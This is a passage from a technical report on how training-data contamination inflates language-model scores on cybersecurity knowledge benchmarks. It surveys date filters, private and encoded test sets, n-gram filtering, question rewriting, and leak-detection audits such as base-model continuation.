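A stricter rule uses the model's release date instead of its training cutoff. For a small set of new vulnerabilities in *REVELIO*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted only CVEs disclosed after the release of every model they tested. A model cannot have trained on anything newer than its own release, unless the developer updates it later under the same name. Because the rule doesn't depend on the cutoff, it also works for a model like Kimi K2.5. However, the tester loses every item from the months between the end of training and the release.

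### How the established benchmarks fare

If the eligibility date is 2 March 2026, ten of the eleven benchmarks in the previous section fail on their release dates alone, which run from September 2020 (MMLU) to April 2025 (CSEBenchmark). The eleventh, CyberCertBench, came out after that date, in April 2026, but fails at step 4 because its questions were already on exam-preparation websites, in many cases probably for years.

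A benchmark's items are exposed if it was public before the model's training cutoff, but they may still be old if it came out afterwards. CTIBench appeared in June 2024. According to *Fine-tuning RoBERTa for CVE-to-CWE Classification* (Mosievskiy, 2026), the benchmark's task of matching CVEs to weakness types has one set of 1,000 CVEs from 2023–2024 and another of 1,000 from 2011–2021, so the second set was already old at release. CSEBenchmark is a milder case. It is newer than the February 2025 cutoff of Claude Haiku 4.5, so that model has probably not seen the questions, but it may well have been trained on the textbooks and web pages behind them.

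Failing the check shows that the model could have trained on the benchmark's questions, but doesn't prove that it did. The developer's web crawler may have missed the page, or the developer may have filtered it out, so a score on an exposed benchmark may be uninflated. Outsiders can seldom get the evidence to show whether the model trained on the questions, so many benchmarks will permanently remain classed as "exposed".

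### AthenaBench: refilling a test from live databases

The obvious way to update an ageing benchmark is to refill it with newer records. AthenaBench, the extension of CTIBench, does this for threat intelligence, the work of gathering and interpreting information about attackers and vulnerabilities. Much of the benchmark comes from a program that fetches NVD and ATT&CK records for whatever period the tester sets.

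The two vulnerability tasks are the simplest. For the first, the program downloads every CVE published between 1 January and 31 July 2025 and keeps those with exactly one CWE weakness type. It then removes duplicates and descriptions of fewer than 25 words. The questions take the same form as in CTIBench. One item describes a WordPress shop plugin as open to "Cross-Site Request Forgery", which is the name of the correct answer, CWE-352. In the second task, the model must give the CVSS severity ratings instead.

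For two more tasks, the program selects ATT&CK techniques that MITRE created or modified between January 2024 and July 2025. GPT-5 turns each description into a short attack story, so that a model cannot answer by matching phrases from ATT&CK. The tested model has to name either the technique or the recommended countermeasures. The attribution task uses public reports about known groups of attackers. GPT-5 reduces each report to a list of facts without the group's name, and human reviewers check for remaining clues to the group's identity.

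The last task is an ordinary knowledge test. GPT-5 wrote 3,879 five-option questions from ATT&CK, CWE, government advisories, technical standards and regulations such as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. GPT-5 and a Gemini model then answered them, and human reviewers checked every question that either model got wrong. The reviewers removed 279 questions, and Alam and colleagues sampled 3,000 from the rest.

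| Task | Items | Date filter | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge | 3,000 | None described | 92.0 | 89.1 | 81.4 |
| CVE to weakness type | 2,000 | Published Jan–July 2025 | 71.6 | 71.2 | 60.0 |
| CVE to severity | 2,000 | Published Jan–July 2025 | 85.4 | 85.4 | 70.1 |
| Attack story to technique | 500 | Created or modified Jan 2024–July 2025 | 76.0 | 76.2 | 30.4 |
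| Attack story to countermeasures | 500 | Created or modified Jan 2024–July 2025 | 32.6 | 28.4 | 11.1 |
| Report to attacker group | 100 | None described | 39.0 | 31.0 | 26.0 |
| Average of the six | 8,100 in all | | 66.1 | 63.6 | 46.5 |

Most of the figures are accuracy, but the countermeasures score is an F1 score, which penalises both missing and superfluous answers. The severity score is 1 − error ÷ 7.7, where error is the average error in points and 7.7 is the range of severities in the data (2.3 to 10). GPT-5's 85.4% therefore means that it was off by about 1.1 points on average. The overall figure is a simple average of the task scores, so the 100 attribution items count as much as the 3,000 knowledge questions. GPT-5 wrote much of the test, which Alam and colleagues acknowledge may give it a modest advantage.

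AthenaBench only partly passes the date check. Its 4,000 vulnerability items pass for any model whose training ended before 2025. The 1,000 ATT&CK items are doubtful because their filter accepts "modified" techniques, so a technique that has been in the catalogue for years gets through if MITRE corrected its entry in 2024. The scenario in such an item is new, but the link between technique and countermeasure that answers it may be as old as the technique. The remaining 3,100 items have no date filter, and the knowledge questions are based largely on standards and catalogues that have been available as training data for years. The two vulnerability tasks, with a newer date range, are therefore the ones to use for a clean baseline.

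Internet access can also undo the benefit of using new questions. When Alam and colleagues let GPT-5 search the web, its score rose from 32.6 to 51.9 on countermeasures and from 39.0 to 63.0 on attribution. In one case, the model found the ATT&CK page with the answer. They left the vulnerability tasks out of this experiment because a search would directly turn up the NVD entry.

### New text can hold old knowledge

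In *AntiLeakBench*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that collecting new material is not enough to avoid contamination, because a newly published exam question or programming problem may repeat something that has been around for years. This objection could apply to the contest problems in *Harness or Model?* and the ATT&CK items in AthenaBench.

Their own method, which is not specific to security, builds questions from facts that have changed. It uses Wikidata, a public database of statements with start and end dates, such as "Lionel Messi, member of sports team, Paris Saint-Germain". A program looks for statements whose last part changed after the model's training cutoff, as when Messi moved to Inter Miami. It then finds a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change and fills in a question template. In the multiple-choice form, the four options are the new answer,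 the outdated answer, an unrelated answer and "Unknown". Choosing the outdated answer suggests that the model is relying on old training data.

A tester can update the benchmark by downloading the latest copy of Wikidata and running the program again, with no other human labour. Human checkers judged about 97% of the answers in a sample to be correct.

The same could be done with security catalogues. MITRE split the ATT&CK tactic "Defense Evasion" in April 2026, so the old name could serve as the outdated answer option. But a model trained before April cannot know the new names. Wu and colleagues solve this by putting the Wikipedia article in the prompt, so their benchmark tests reading more than knowledge. A question about a fact that appeared after the cutoff cannot measure whether the model knows that fact, and researchers disagree about what such questions measure instead.

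CVE-to-CWE questions mostly avoid this problem. They ask the model to match a new vulnerability to an established type of weakness, and recognising these types is what the task is meant to test. A new record prevents the model from recalling the answer but still lets it use what it knows. However, it may not need to know much. Mosievskiy trained a simple classifier that only weighs words and word pairs, and it correctly categorised 84.9% of unseen descriptions. Those descriptions were easier than average, because the test set included only records on which the NVD and an AI model agreed. Even so, a new description is a poor test of understanding if it names the weakness.

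### How few items remain

For recent models, existing benchmarks often have almost no questions that pass the date check. The table uses the cutoffs that Jang and colleagues collected, plus the Opus 4.8 cutoff from Arjmandi. The last column applies the same cutoffs to AthenaBench's vulnerability records, without a buffer.

| Model | Documented cutoff | Post-cutoff CVEs in KEX-bench, of 40 | Post-cutoff months in AthenaBench's CVE tasks |
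|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | January 2025 | 3 | February to July 2025 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | 3 | March to July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | May 2025 | 1 | June and July 2025 |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.3-Codex | 31 August 2025 | 1 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31 January 2026 | Not tested | None |

Only three distinct CVEs in KEX-bench postdate the training cutoff of any of its models. Several models and agent programs attempted these same three CVEs, producing 16 post-cutoff attempts in each of the two test settings. Of those 16, 13 were on Windows, where the tasks differ from the Linux ones. Jang and colleagues therefore reported the counts and did not calculate separate success rates for old and new items.

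Hou and colleagues built their fresh set from scratch, and it contains only ten CVEs. The CVEs also have limited variety, since they come from five software projects and four of them are in just two source files.

Samples of this size cannot give a baseline. The standard error of a score p on n independent items is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

For a model with a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is about 26 percentage points with three questions and 14 with ten. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes 336 questions.

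Knowledge questions take much less work to make than the practical tasks in those two studies. Each of the ten fresh CVEs needed working builds of the software before and after the fix, while a CVE-to-CWE question needs only a description and a label. At AthenaBench's rate of nine usable records a day, collecting 336 items takes about five weeks. NIST now adds weakness types only to priority CVEs, so that rate may no longer hold, and a test built from the newest records may over-represent priority CVEs.

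Hacking contests are another source of new material. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, counted 192 online contests between January and August 2025 and tested models live in five of them, each with 16 to 55 unreleased challenges. The challenges measure practical skill, so they can't replace a knowledge test.

Some topics offer no new material for questions. The definition of confidentiality doesn't change from month to month, and ATT&CK has only a few hundred techniques, most of them not new. A test made entirely of post-cutoff items will therefore have many questions about recent vulnerabilities and few about the principles that fill textbooks and certification exams.

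### Why a fixed benchmark goes stale

Each new generation of models tends to have a later cutoff, so the clean part of a fixed benchmark shrinks. AthenaBench's vulnerability records cover seven months, all of which were usable for a model whose data ended in 2024. Two months remain usable for Opus 4.6, which has a May 2025 cutoff, or one after a 30-day buffer, and none remain for GPT-5.4.

Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that security benchmarks also age faster than most because the field keeps changing. Software makers patch old flaws and new kinds of attack appear, so a test built on last year's CVEs measures familiarity with last year's problems. They cite intrusion-detection datasets from the 1990s that were obsolete within two years but stayed in use among researchers for more than a decade. They are mainly concerned with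 tests of AI agents, but a knowledge test built on CVE records ages in the same way.

Abdelnabi and colleagues would like a security benchmark's questions to change over time, as the basket of goods in a consumer price index changes with people's purchases. But spring and autumn scores would not be directly comparable, since the autumn questions may be harder, which is a problem for anyone who needs a baseline. As a compromise, they suggest a stable set of tasks for comparison over time and a live set drawn from recent disclosures.

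If the older model is still available, a tester can more directly run both models on questions newer than the later cutoff, since these are also newer than the earlier one, and discard the old score. The same method works for comparing a model before and after security training, provided that the added training data also ends before the eligibility date.

New questions do not prevent distributional contamination. Abdelnabi and colleagues hypothesize that practice on the general format of security tests is enough to raise scores. Once a live set is public, the next generation of models may also train on it, so its makers must either build another or keep the questions private.

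## Writing new questions and keeping them private

An unpublished question can't turn up in a web crawl. If it also stays off the servers of the companies whose models are being tested, it is as clean for next year's models as for this year's, and testers don't have to rely on stated training cutoffs. Private questions can also cover subjects that produce no new material, such as the principles behind access control, and scores stay comparable over time because the questions don't change.

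Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, add an argument from economics. A developer who knows the exact questions can tune a model to them, but one who knows only the subject has to improve the model across all of it, because any part might be tested. In most of the theoretical models they review, it is better to hide some of the test when the people being tested would otherwise game it, though this result depends on the assumptions of each theoretical model.

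### SRE-Bench

The fullest example in security is SRE-Bench, from *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026). It tests reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does from its compiled file, without the source code. This is a practical skill, so SRE-Bench can't provide a baseline for security *knowledge*, but it gives a good idea of how much work a private test takes and what that work achieves.

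Experts with an average of six years' experience wrote 19 programs from scratch, following design documents that they will never release. The programs average about 16,900 lines of code and include games, file compressors and harmless imitation malware. The team compiled them with various settings and added its own protections against analysis to many of them. This produced 262 program files with six tasks each, 1,572 in total. The work took over 5,000 expert hours.

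One program compresses files into an archive format that exists nowhere else. The model gets the compressor, six archives and their passwords, but no decompressor. It has to write one, and a script checks whether the output matches the original files exactly.

To limit what their own paper could leak, Spence and colleagues describe the programs only in as much detail as an analyst could easily recover from the files, and they replace the names of critical algorithms with those of similar ones. Several tasks also use fresh secrets in every run, so a memorised solution would fail, a protection that multiple-choice questions lack.

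In the public test, GPT-5.6 Sol earned 61.4% of the available points and Claude Fable 5.1 earned 43.0%. GPT-6 Astra earned 92.4%, but only 181 of its 262 runs could be graded, mostly because it refused the others on safety grounds. None of the graded runs involved game files, and games were its weakest area in internal runs of OpenAI's models without safeguards or a budget limit. In those runs, it fully solved a file in 88.0% of attempts and solved 99.2% of the files at least once in four tries. SRE-Bench is therefore close to saturation for the strongest models, even though its files are unpublished. Keeping a benchmark private can prevent contamination through several model releases, but the benchmark still gets easier as models improve.

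Spence and colleagues tested whether unseen code and realistic size both matter by giving two models three compressors, each in eight builds without added protection.

| Program | Origin | Model | Average tasks solved, of 6 | Builds fully solved, of 8 | Cost | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Private, about 1,100 lines | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.00 | 8 | $0.90 | 4.5 |
| Minimal | Private, about 1,100 lines | GPT-5.5 | 6.00 | 8 | $1.60 | 7.0 |
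| Gzip variant | Public code, about 200 lines changed | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.00 | 8 | $2.19 | 9.9 |
| Gzip variant | Public code, about 200 lines changed | GPT-5.5 | 6.00 | 8 | $2.78 | 10.8 |
| RevCompress | Private, full size | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.62 | 7 | $31.45 | 94.6 |
| RevCompress | Private, full size | GPT-5.5 | 3.75 | 3 | $24.37 | 97.4 |

The paper concludes that the models recognised the gzip code and so skipped most of the analysis. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a difference in difficulty. RevCompress chains six modified compression algorithms and adds error correction, while ordinary gzip uses one well-documented method, so RevCompress would probably be harder even if its code were public. A fair comparison would need a public program of equal difficulty. The result for Minimal is easier to interpret because Minimal was entirely private and both models still solved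 all of it for under two dollars a build.

### Private sets of knowledge questions

No cybersecurity knowledge benchmark is confirmed to be both newly written and private. Companies may well have some in-house, but the private security tests that companies and academics describe measure practical skills rather than knowledge. *CyScenarioBench*, from the AI security company Irregular, has models carry out multi-stage attacks on simulated organisations. *PentestEval* withholds its task inputs and answers before evaluation.

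The nearest candidate is a quiz called AI Showdown. RSAC's *Human Experts Can’t Beat Most LLMs at a Cybersecurity Knowledge Competition* describes how the organisers of a large security conference put 625 four-option questions on 21 topics to 39 models and 279 attendees. The attendees got nearly 33% of their answers wrong, and only three of the models did worse. The human group is far larger than CyberMetric's 30 volunteers, though the players chose to take part and gave only about nine answers each. RSAC doesn't state whether the questions are public, so a tester can't count them as private, and the attendees have already seen many of them.

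### Four problems with secrecy

Readers can't check private questions. Experts could find errors in about 6.5% of MMLU because anyone can download it, but outsiders couldn't detect the same error rate in a private set. It can even be unclear what the questions test. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) discusses a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons, which Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4. Readers could not tell whether it tested simple recall or something harder. The paper recommends publishing one sample question with its answer, which reveals little of the set.

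Truong and colleagues would publish much more. They would keep a benchmark's content (the questions, answer key and scoring) private but publish its design (what it is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does). The makers of the SAT, the American college admissions test, do this. For a security knowledge test, the published part could include the topics, the number of questions on each, how experts wrote and checked the questions, and some human scores. This is good advice, but publishing the design wouldn't reveal errors in the answer key. An outside expert has to check the questions under a confidentiality agreement and publish the error rate.

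Readers also have to trust whoever holds the questions. Truong and colleagues point to Scale AI, which ranks models on private tests while also selling training data to model developers. SRE-Bench has co-authors at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models took the top five places in its public test, though there is no sign that this affected the scores. The SRE-Bench team offers to run other researchers' models on request, but outsiders still cannot inspect the files.

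A second problem is that using a private benchmark exposes it. Most commercial models run on the developer's servers, so the tester has to send every question there, and the developer could store it. *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* (2024) reviewed published evaluations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and counted those that had passed test data to OpenAI in a way that let the company use it to improve its models. This often happened because researchers had used the ChatGPT website. The answer key normally stays with the tester, but a developer with the questions could have a stronger model answer them.

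The usual defence is to replace the hidden questions regularly, which loses some of the comparability that made them attractive. Scale AI also excludes models that may already have seen its prompts. Neither step is necessary for a model whose weights are free to download, because testers can run it on their own machines without sending the questions to anyone else. So a team that trains an open Qwen model on security text can use the same private test before and after training, as long as the test stays out of the training data.

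Writing new tests also takes expert time. SRE-Bench took more than 260 expert hours per program, including work on the grading and protection software. Knowledge questions take much less. If writing and checking one takes three hours, the 336 questions needed for a standard error of 2.5 points would take about 1,000 hours, a fifth of the total for SRE-Bench. That is manageable for a large company but a lot for a university group, though the group can reuse the questions on every model it tests until they leak or become too easy.

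Secrecy prevents only direct contamination, as Angulo and colleagues point out, and this is its most serious limit for a knowledge test. Spence and colleagues avoided derivative contamination by also keeping their source material, the programs' code, private within the team. The writer of a knowledge test can't do the same, because a security professional couldn't be expected to know a fact that appears in no public document. The remaining option is to write questions that no single document answers.

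Keeping questions private also gives no protection if they were already public, as with the exam questions that Keppler and colleagues withhold in CyberCertBench. Before relying on a "private" benchmark, a tester should check where each question first appeared.

### Publishing questions in a form that models cannot learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) objects to both private benchmarks and constantly refreshed ones. Private testing depends on a trusted third party, which limits how often people can test and puts open-source developers with little money at a disadvantage. The third party also needs either the model's weights, which companies rarely share, or access through the company's servers, which may expose the questions. Refreshed benchmarks take constant work, soon end up in training data, and make it hard to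 track progress. The paper proposes publishing each benchmark once, in an encoded form that a model can answer but not train on.

The method relies on a difference between how Transformers answer questions and how they learn. Most current language models are Transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a "key" and a "value", and stores them in the KV cache for use in processing later tokens. After reading a question, the model can write its answer without the text, using only the cache and one more list of numbers, the last token's hidden state from the second-to-last layer.

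Training does need the text, because it adjusts the model to make each actual next token more probable. The quantity it minimises is

loss = −Σ log P(token t | all tokens before t)

and nobody can compute this for a question whose tokens are missing. The benchmark's makers would therefore publish, for each question,

(keys and values from every layer, last hidden state, answer)

with only the answer in plain text. In a CVE-to-CWE item, a large block of numbers would replace the description of the flaw, followed by a readable "CWE-352".

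One model can't directly use another model's cache, so the makers would encode the questions with a widely used "anchor" model. Anyone testing a different model would calculate a conversion from the anchor's internal numbers to that model's, then reuse it for every benchmark encoded with the same anchor. For the longer term, Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest describing each question by its similarity to a few hundred public reference texts, which would give all models a common format.

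The files would be large but manageable. A cache for 100,000 tokens takes about 50 GB with Llama 2 7B, or 350 MB with extreme compression. At those rates, 2,500 questions of 100 tokens each would need 125 GB uncompressed, or a little under 1 GB compressed.

This is still a proposal, and Al-Lawati and colleagues report no experiments of their own. They cite earlier work in which researchers joined parts of different networks with little loss of performance. That isn't enough for a baseline, because if conversion lowers one model's score by three points and leaves another's unchanged, the ranking may reflect the conversion. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest checking this by encoding existing public benchmarks and comparing the scores with those from the plain text, which would be a sensible first experiment.

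Attackers may also be able to recover the questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have reconstructed text from KV caches, though with much less success on newer model designs. The cache lets the anchor model continue from the question, so anyone with that model could instead add an instruction to repeat the question and read the output, which may be easier. Heavy compression might garble the output, but a benchmark's makers would need to test this before publishing anything.

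One defence they mention is for the anchor model's owner to withhold its weights and encode questions as a service. This brings back the trusted third party, although they point out that encoding questions would be a much smaller job than running every test. Companies that sell access to closed models would also have to cooperate, because the conversion requires the model's weights and their public services normally accept text, not caches. Encoding can't help a benchmark whose plain text is already online, which is true of nearly every cybersecurity knowledge benchmark in use.

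## Filtering training data and auditing public benchmarks

Replacing every public benchmark would be wasteful. SecBench alone has tens of thousands of questions, far more than are needed for a precise score, and anyone can run them. When teams use the same questions and prompts, their scores are comparable across models and years. Ovadia and colleagues could compare their two MiST models with eight other security models on the same 13 tests because all the tests and models are free to download. Outsiders can also check public questions for errors.

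These benchmarks can still be useful if someone can remove or measure the contamination. Developers can delete benchmark text from the training data before training a model, and teams that receive a finished model can look for signs of leaked items and adjust the score. Both methods work less well when the benchmark text has been reworded.

### Matching word sequences

To find benchmark text in training data, developers usually search for long runs of words that also occur in the benchmark. MiST is a good example because its makers used the method on security benchmarks and described each step:

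1. They deleted from their source corpus every CVE record that CTIBench uses in its weakness-type and severity tasks. They also deleted code records whose fixes appear in the test or validation data of PrimeVul, a benchmark on spotting vulnerable code.
2. They had a model write synthetic training text from the remaining sources, but never in multiple-choice form, since practice with the format can also raise scores.
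3. They gathered 27,201 segments of benchmark text, including questions, reference answers and instructions. A program put these in lower case, stripped the punctuation and cut them into overlapping sequences of 13 words, about 467,000 of them distinct.
4. The program cut up every training sample in the same way and dropped any that contained even one of those sequences.

This filtering removed about 3.78% of the candidate samples, or over 130,000. Most of the removed samples came from synthetic text based on MITRE and CVE records, whose wording sometimes overlaps with the benchmarks.

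A benchmark might ask for the weakness in this invented case: "An attacker tricks an administrator into opening a page that silently sends a request to delete a user account." The answer is cross-site request forgery. The sentence has 19 words and therefore seven 13-word sequences, the first running from "An" to "sends a" and the last from "opening" to "account".

One training sample reads, "Here the attacker tricks an administrator into opening a page that silently sends a request, for example to change a password." It shares only one of the seven sequences, from "attacker" to "request", but that is enough for the filter to remove it. Another reads, "An admin clicks a link, and the page quietly orders the server to remove someone's account. This is cross-site request forgery." The filter keeps this sample because it shares no 13-word sequence with the question, even though it describes the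 same case and states the answer.

A much smaller change can have the same effect. All seven sequences contain the word "page", so a copy of the question with "website" instead would also get through. A text of n words has n − 12 sequences, and if n is 25 or less, at least one word is in all of them. (The answer options, left out here, would add more sequences.)

The filter also drops uncontaminated text, because vulnerability records are full of stock phrases. Two unrelated records may both contain "could allow an unauthenticated remote attacker to execute arbitrary code on an affected device". This matters little when the filter removes less than 4% of the data in total.

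### What the filter shows about MiST's scores

The gains from security training varied greatly between tests.

| Test (accuracy, %) | Qwen3-8B | MiST-8B | Qwen3-32B | MiST-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench, multiple choice | 58.2 | 79.3 | 68.4 | 82.7 |
| CTIBench, CVE to weakness type | 53.5 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 76.3 |
| AthenaBench, attack story to technique | 9.4 | 57.3 | 26.0 | 55.2 |
| SecEval | 66.7 | 71.5 | 72.7 | 76.0 |
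| MMLU Computer Security | 78.0 | 83.4 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| Average of all 13 tests | 48.6 | 61.7 | 54.6 | 63.2 |

The three tests at the top show by far the largest gains, and they draw on ATT&CK, CWE and the NVD, which are also among MiST's training sources. The models gained between 0 and 5.4 points on SecEval and MMLU, which draw mostly on other material. Word matching can't show whether MiST learned the catalogues or picked up reworded answers to particular questions.

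The CVE task is the most informative because the records behind its questions were absent from the source corpus. MiST-8B still gained 20 points on it. This gain is unlikely to come from recalling those records from the added training, and more likely to come from practice on the task. Part of the synthetic text explains the weakness types and severity ratings of other vulnerabilities. When Ovadia and colleagues left that part out, the score before the last training stage fell from 74.1% to 65.8%. Whether such practice counts as knowledge or as distributional contamination is debatable.

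None of their comparisons includes a model trained on unfiltered data, so the effect of the filter on the scores is unknown. The filter also covered only the text they added. Alibaba had already pre-trained Qwen3 on data it hasn't published, and any leaks in that data affect the scores both before and after security training.

Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can miss paraphrases, and their own training data includes 233,828 paraphrases of source documents, in which a model changed the words and sentence structure but kept the technical meaning. If the first step missed a record close to a benchmark question, this rewording could remove the sequences that the filter looks for. Such records therefore have to be removed from the source data before any synthetic text is generated.

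Word matching would also have missed the rephrased test items in the 2023 experiment that Angulo and colleagues cite.

### Rewriting the questions

Instead of cleaning the training data, a benchmark's makers can change the questions so that a memorised answer no longer fits. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, built a general knowledge test this way. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public web pages, narrowed them down to 20,000 and applied three rules:

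- Rephrase the question without changing its meaning.
- Shuffle the options.
- In about half of the questions, replace a random option with "None of the other choices".

The SecBench question about an organisation that shuts down a risky service offers risk reduction, avoidance, transfer and acceptance as options. The third rule would replace "avoidance", the correct answer, with "None of the other choices", which would then be correct. A model that has only memorised "avoidance" can't find it and has to rule out the other three options.

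Zhao and colleagues measured the scores after each rule:

| Version of the questions (accuracy, %) | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rules | 79.8 | 65.3 | 63.8 |
| Rephrased | 78.6 | 63.1 | 62.3 |
| Rephrased and shuffled | 77.9 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| Rephrased, shuffled, option replaced | 73.4 | 58.2 | 57.1 |

Zhao and colleagues take the falling scores as evidence that their rules work. That is reasonable for the first two rules, which should not make a question harder, but they lowered GPT-4o's score by only 1.9 points. Replacing an option lowered it by another 4.5 points, but that change makes a question harder even for a model that has never seen it. The gap between GPT-4o's 88.0% on MMLU and its 73.4% on MMLU-CF is also weak evidence of contamination, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose harder questions.

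Their best idea may be splitting the result into 10,000 published questions and 10,000 similar private ones. Before publication, almost every model's scores on the two halves were within a point of each other. If a later model does clearly better on the public half, that half has probably leaked into its training data. For a model with about 70% accuracy, the standard error of the difference is roughly 0.65 points, so a gap of two points would stand out. A security benchmark with 1,000 questions in each half would have a standard error of about two points and could detect only a large leak.

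*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues, 2025) used only paraphrasing to reduce the effect of leaks. The study reworded 142 questions from online courses by Codio, Google and IBM, and 124 from public quiz pages. GPT-5 Mini answered 84% of the quiz questions and 88% of the course questions correctly. These scores are for the reworded questions only, so we can't tell whether the rewording made any difference.

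It probably does little against a serious leak. In *When Benchmarks Leak*, Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026) deliberately leaked MMLU questions to three models, showing each question three times during further training. They also trained a clean version of each model on the same amount of data without the questions. The table gives the contaminated model's lead over the clean one in percentage points.

| Model | Leaked questions, original wording | Leaked questions, paraphrased | Other MMLU questions |
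|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 23.5 | 20.1 | 7.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 44.1 | 44.1 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.5 | 33.6 | 12.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions reduced Qwen2.5's advantage by 3.4 points and Mistral's not at all. The models had learned which answer belongs to which question, not just the exact wording. They also improved on MMLU questions that had never leaked, perhaps because they had practised the style, and rewording individual questions can't remove that advantage. However, the short training run included each leaked question three times, which is much heavier exposure than one web page among trillions of tokens. Rewording may help more when a model has memorized the questions less strongly.

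Chai and colleagues also object to dropping the suspect questions, because the shortened benchmark is no longer comparable with the original and detectors miss some leaks. Their alternative keeps each question's wording but slightly alters the numbers that represent it inside the model, using the parent model as a guide. On the leaked questions, this lowered the contaminated Qwen2.5's score from 90.5% to 78.5%, about halfway to the clean model's 67.0%. Having another model reword the questions during the test lowered it only to 89.8%.

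### Guessing a removed option

An audit of a finished model looks for behaviour that is hard to explain unless the model has seen the test. One such audit hides a wrong option from a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. Someone who knows the subject can work out the right answer, but normally not the exact wording of a wrong one.

Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, ran this audit on Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They used only questions whose options were numbers, formulas or phrases of at most five words, so that requiring an exact match was fair. For each question, they hid a randomly chosen wrong option, showed the model the question and any options before the hidden one, and asked for the hidden text.

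All three models correctly guessed far more options on older public benchmarks than on new questions that Islam and colleagues generated. They also guessed some options on the new questions, possibly because those options followed a pattern. A correct guess alone therefore doesn't prove contamination, and the audit needs new questions of the same kind for comparison.

Security questions would need particular care because their options often come from a short standard list. Anyone who knows the four usual responses to risk can complete "reduction, avoidance, transfer" with "acceptance" without having seen the SecBench item. The CSEBenchmark question on local authentication would be a better test because few people would think of offering weaker passwords as an option.

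### Letting a base model keep writing

The most direct evidence of leaks comes from base models, which have been through pre-training but not post-training. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four public base models some solved examples and one test question, and let each model keep writing after its answer, up to a length limit. A base model tends to continue in the same format by making up another question, but if it has memorised the benchmark, it may write out the real next question.

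Qin and colleagues counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its options and the right answer exactly, apart from capitals and spacing. They ignored anything already in the prompt.

ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out 6.9% of MMLU and 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of 500 science questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base wrote out less than 0.1% of MMLU and none of OpenBookQA. ERNIE also reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a programming benchmark. In one run, it answered a question about saving money for a holiday, then produced 15 more questions in the same order as the test file, 14 of them exact matches. The order suggests that the training data contained a copy of the whole test, though not that anyone put it there on purpose.

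The MMLU figure is probably too low. The models could write only 256 tokens per MMLU question, compared with 1,024 for OpenBookQA. When only the question had to match, and not the options and answer, 11.3% of the MMLU questions appeared. A result of zero doesn't prove that a benchmark is clean, because a model may have memorized an item without reproducing it under these conditions.

False positives are possible too. WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. Given one sentence, a model can often produce the other, and all four models reproduced 12.6% to 14.4% of the test this way. Qin and colleagues don't treat these matches as evidence of a leak.

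### Recomputing the score

Qin and colleagues then marked every leaked item wrong but kept it in the total. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17% to 68.55%, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The other three lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. About a third of the smallest losses comes from WinoGrande, whose matches are still included in the calculation.

The recomputed score is a penalty, not an estimate of ability, because the model could have answered many of the leaked items anyway. If c is the share of leaked items, the accuracy on the remaining items is

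accuracy on other items = recomputed score ÷ (1 − c)

This gives a rather different picture of ERNIE:

| Benchmark | Leaked items | Original score | Score with leaked items marked wrong | Accuracy on other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 6.9% | 86.94 | 80.57 | 86.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.4% | 98.60 | 14.20 | 97.3 |
| GPQA-Main | 34.6% | 59.15 | 32.81 | 50.2 |

On MMLU, the detected leaks seem to have added less than half a point. OpenBookQA is easy for modern models, and ERNIE did nearly as well on the 73 questions that it didn't write out. GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions, is much harder, and the leak there appears to have added about nine points. The same calculation for all 20 benchmarks gives an average of about 84%, which would still put ERNIE first.

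That figure may be too high. If the whole test file was in the training data, ERNIE may also have memorised questions it never wrote out, and the leaked questions may differ in difficulty from the rest. The true figure probably lies between the two averages, which are more than 15 points apart. The audit is therefore much better at showing that a benchmark has leaked than at correcting the score.

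### What closed models allow

Testers can reach most commercial models only through the developer's servers, so they cannot use several of these methods on those models. The table also includes an older check for whether a model assigns unusually high probabilities to the exact wording of a test. Qin and colleagues caution that such probabilities can occur without memorisation.

| Method | What the tester needs | Possible on a closed model? |
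|---|---|---|
| Word-sequence matching | The training data | Only for the developer |
| Continuation test | A base model that continues raw text | Usually not |
| Probability check | The probability of each token in the question | Usually not |
| Altering the model's internal numbers | The model's weights | Only for the developer |
| Option guessing | Ordinary questions and answers | Yes |
| Rewriting the questions | Ordinary questions and answers | Yes |

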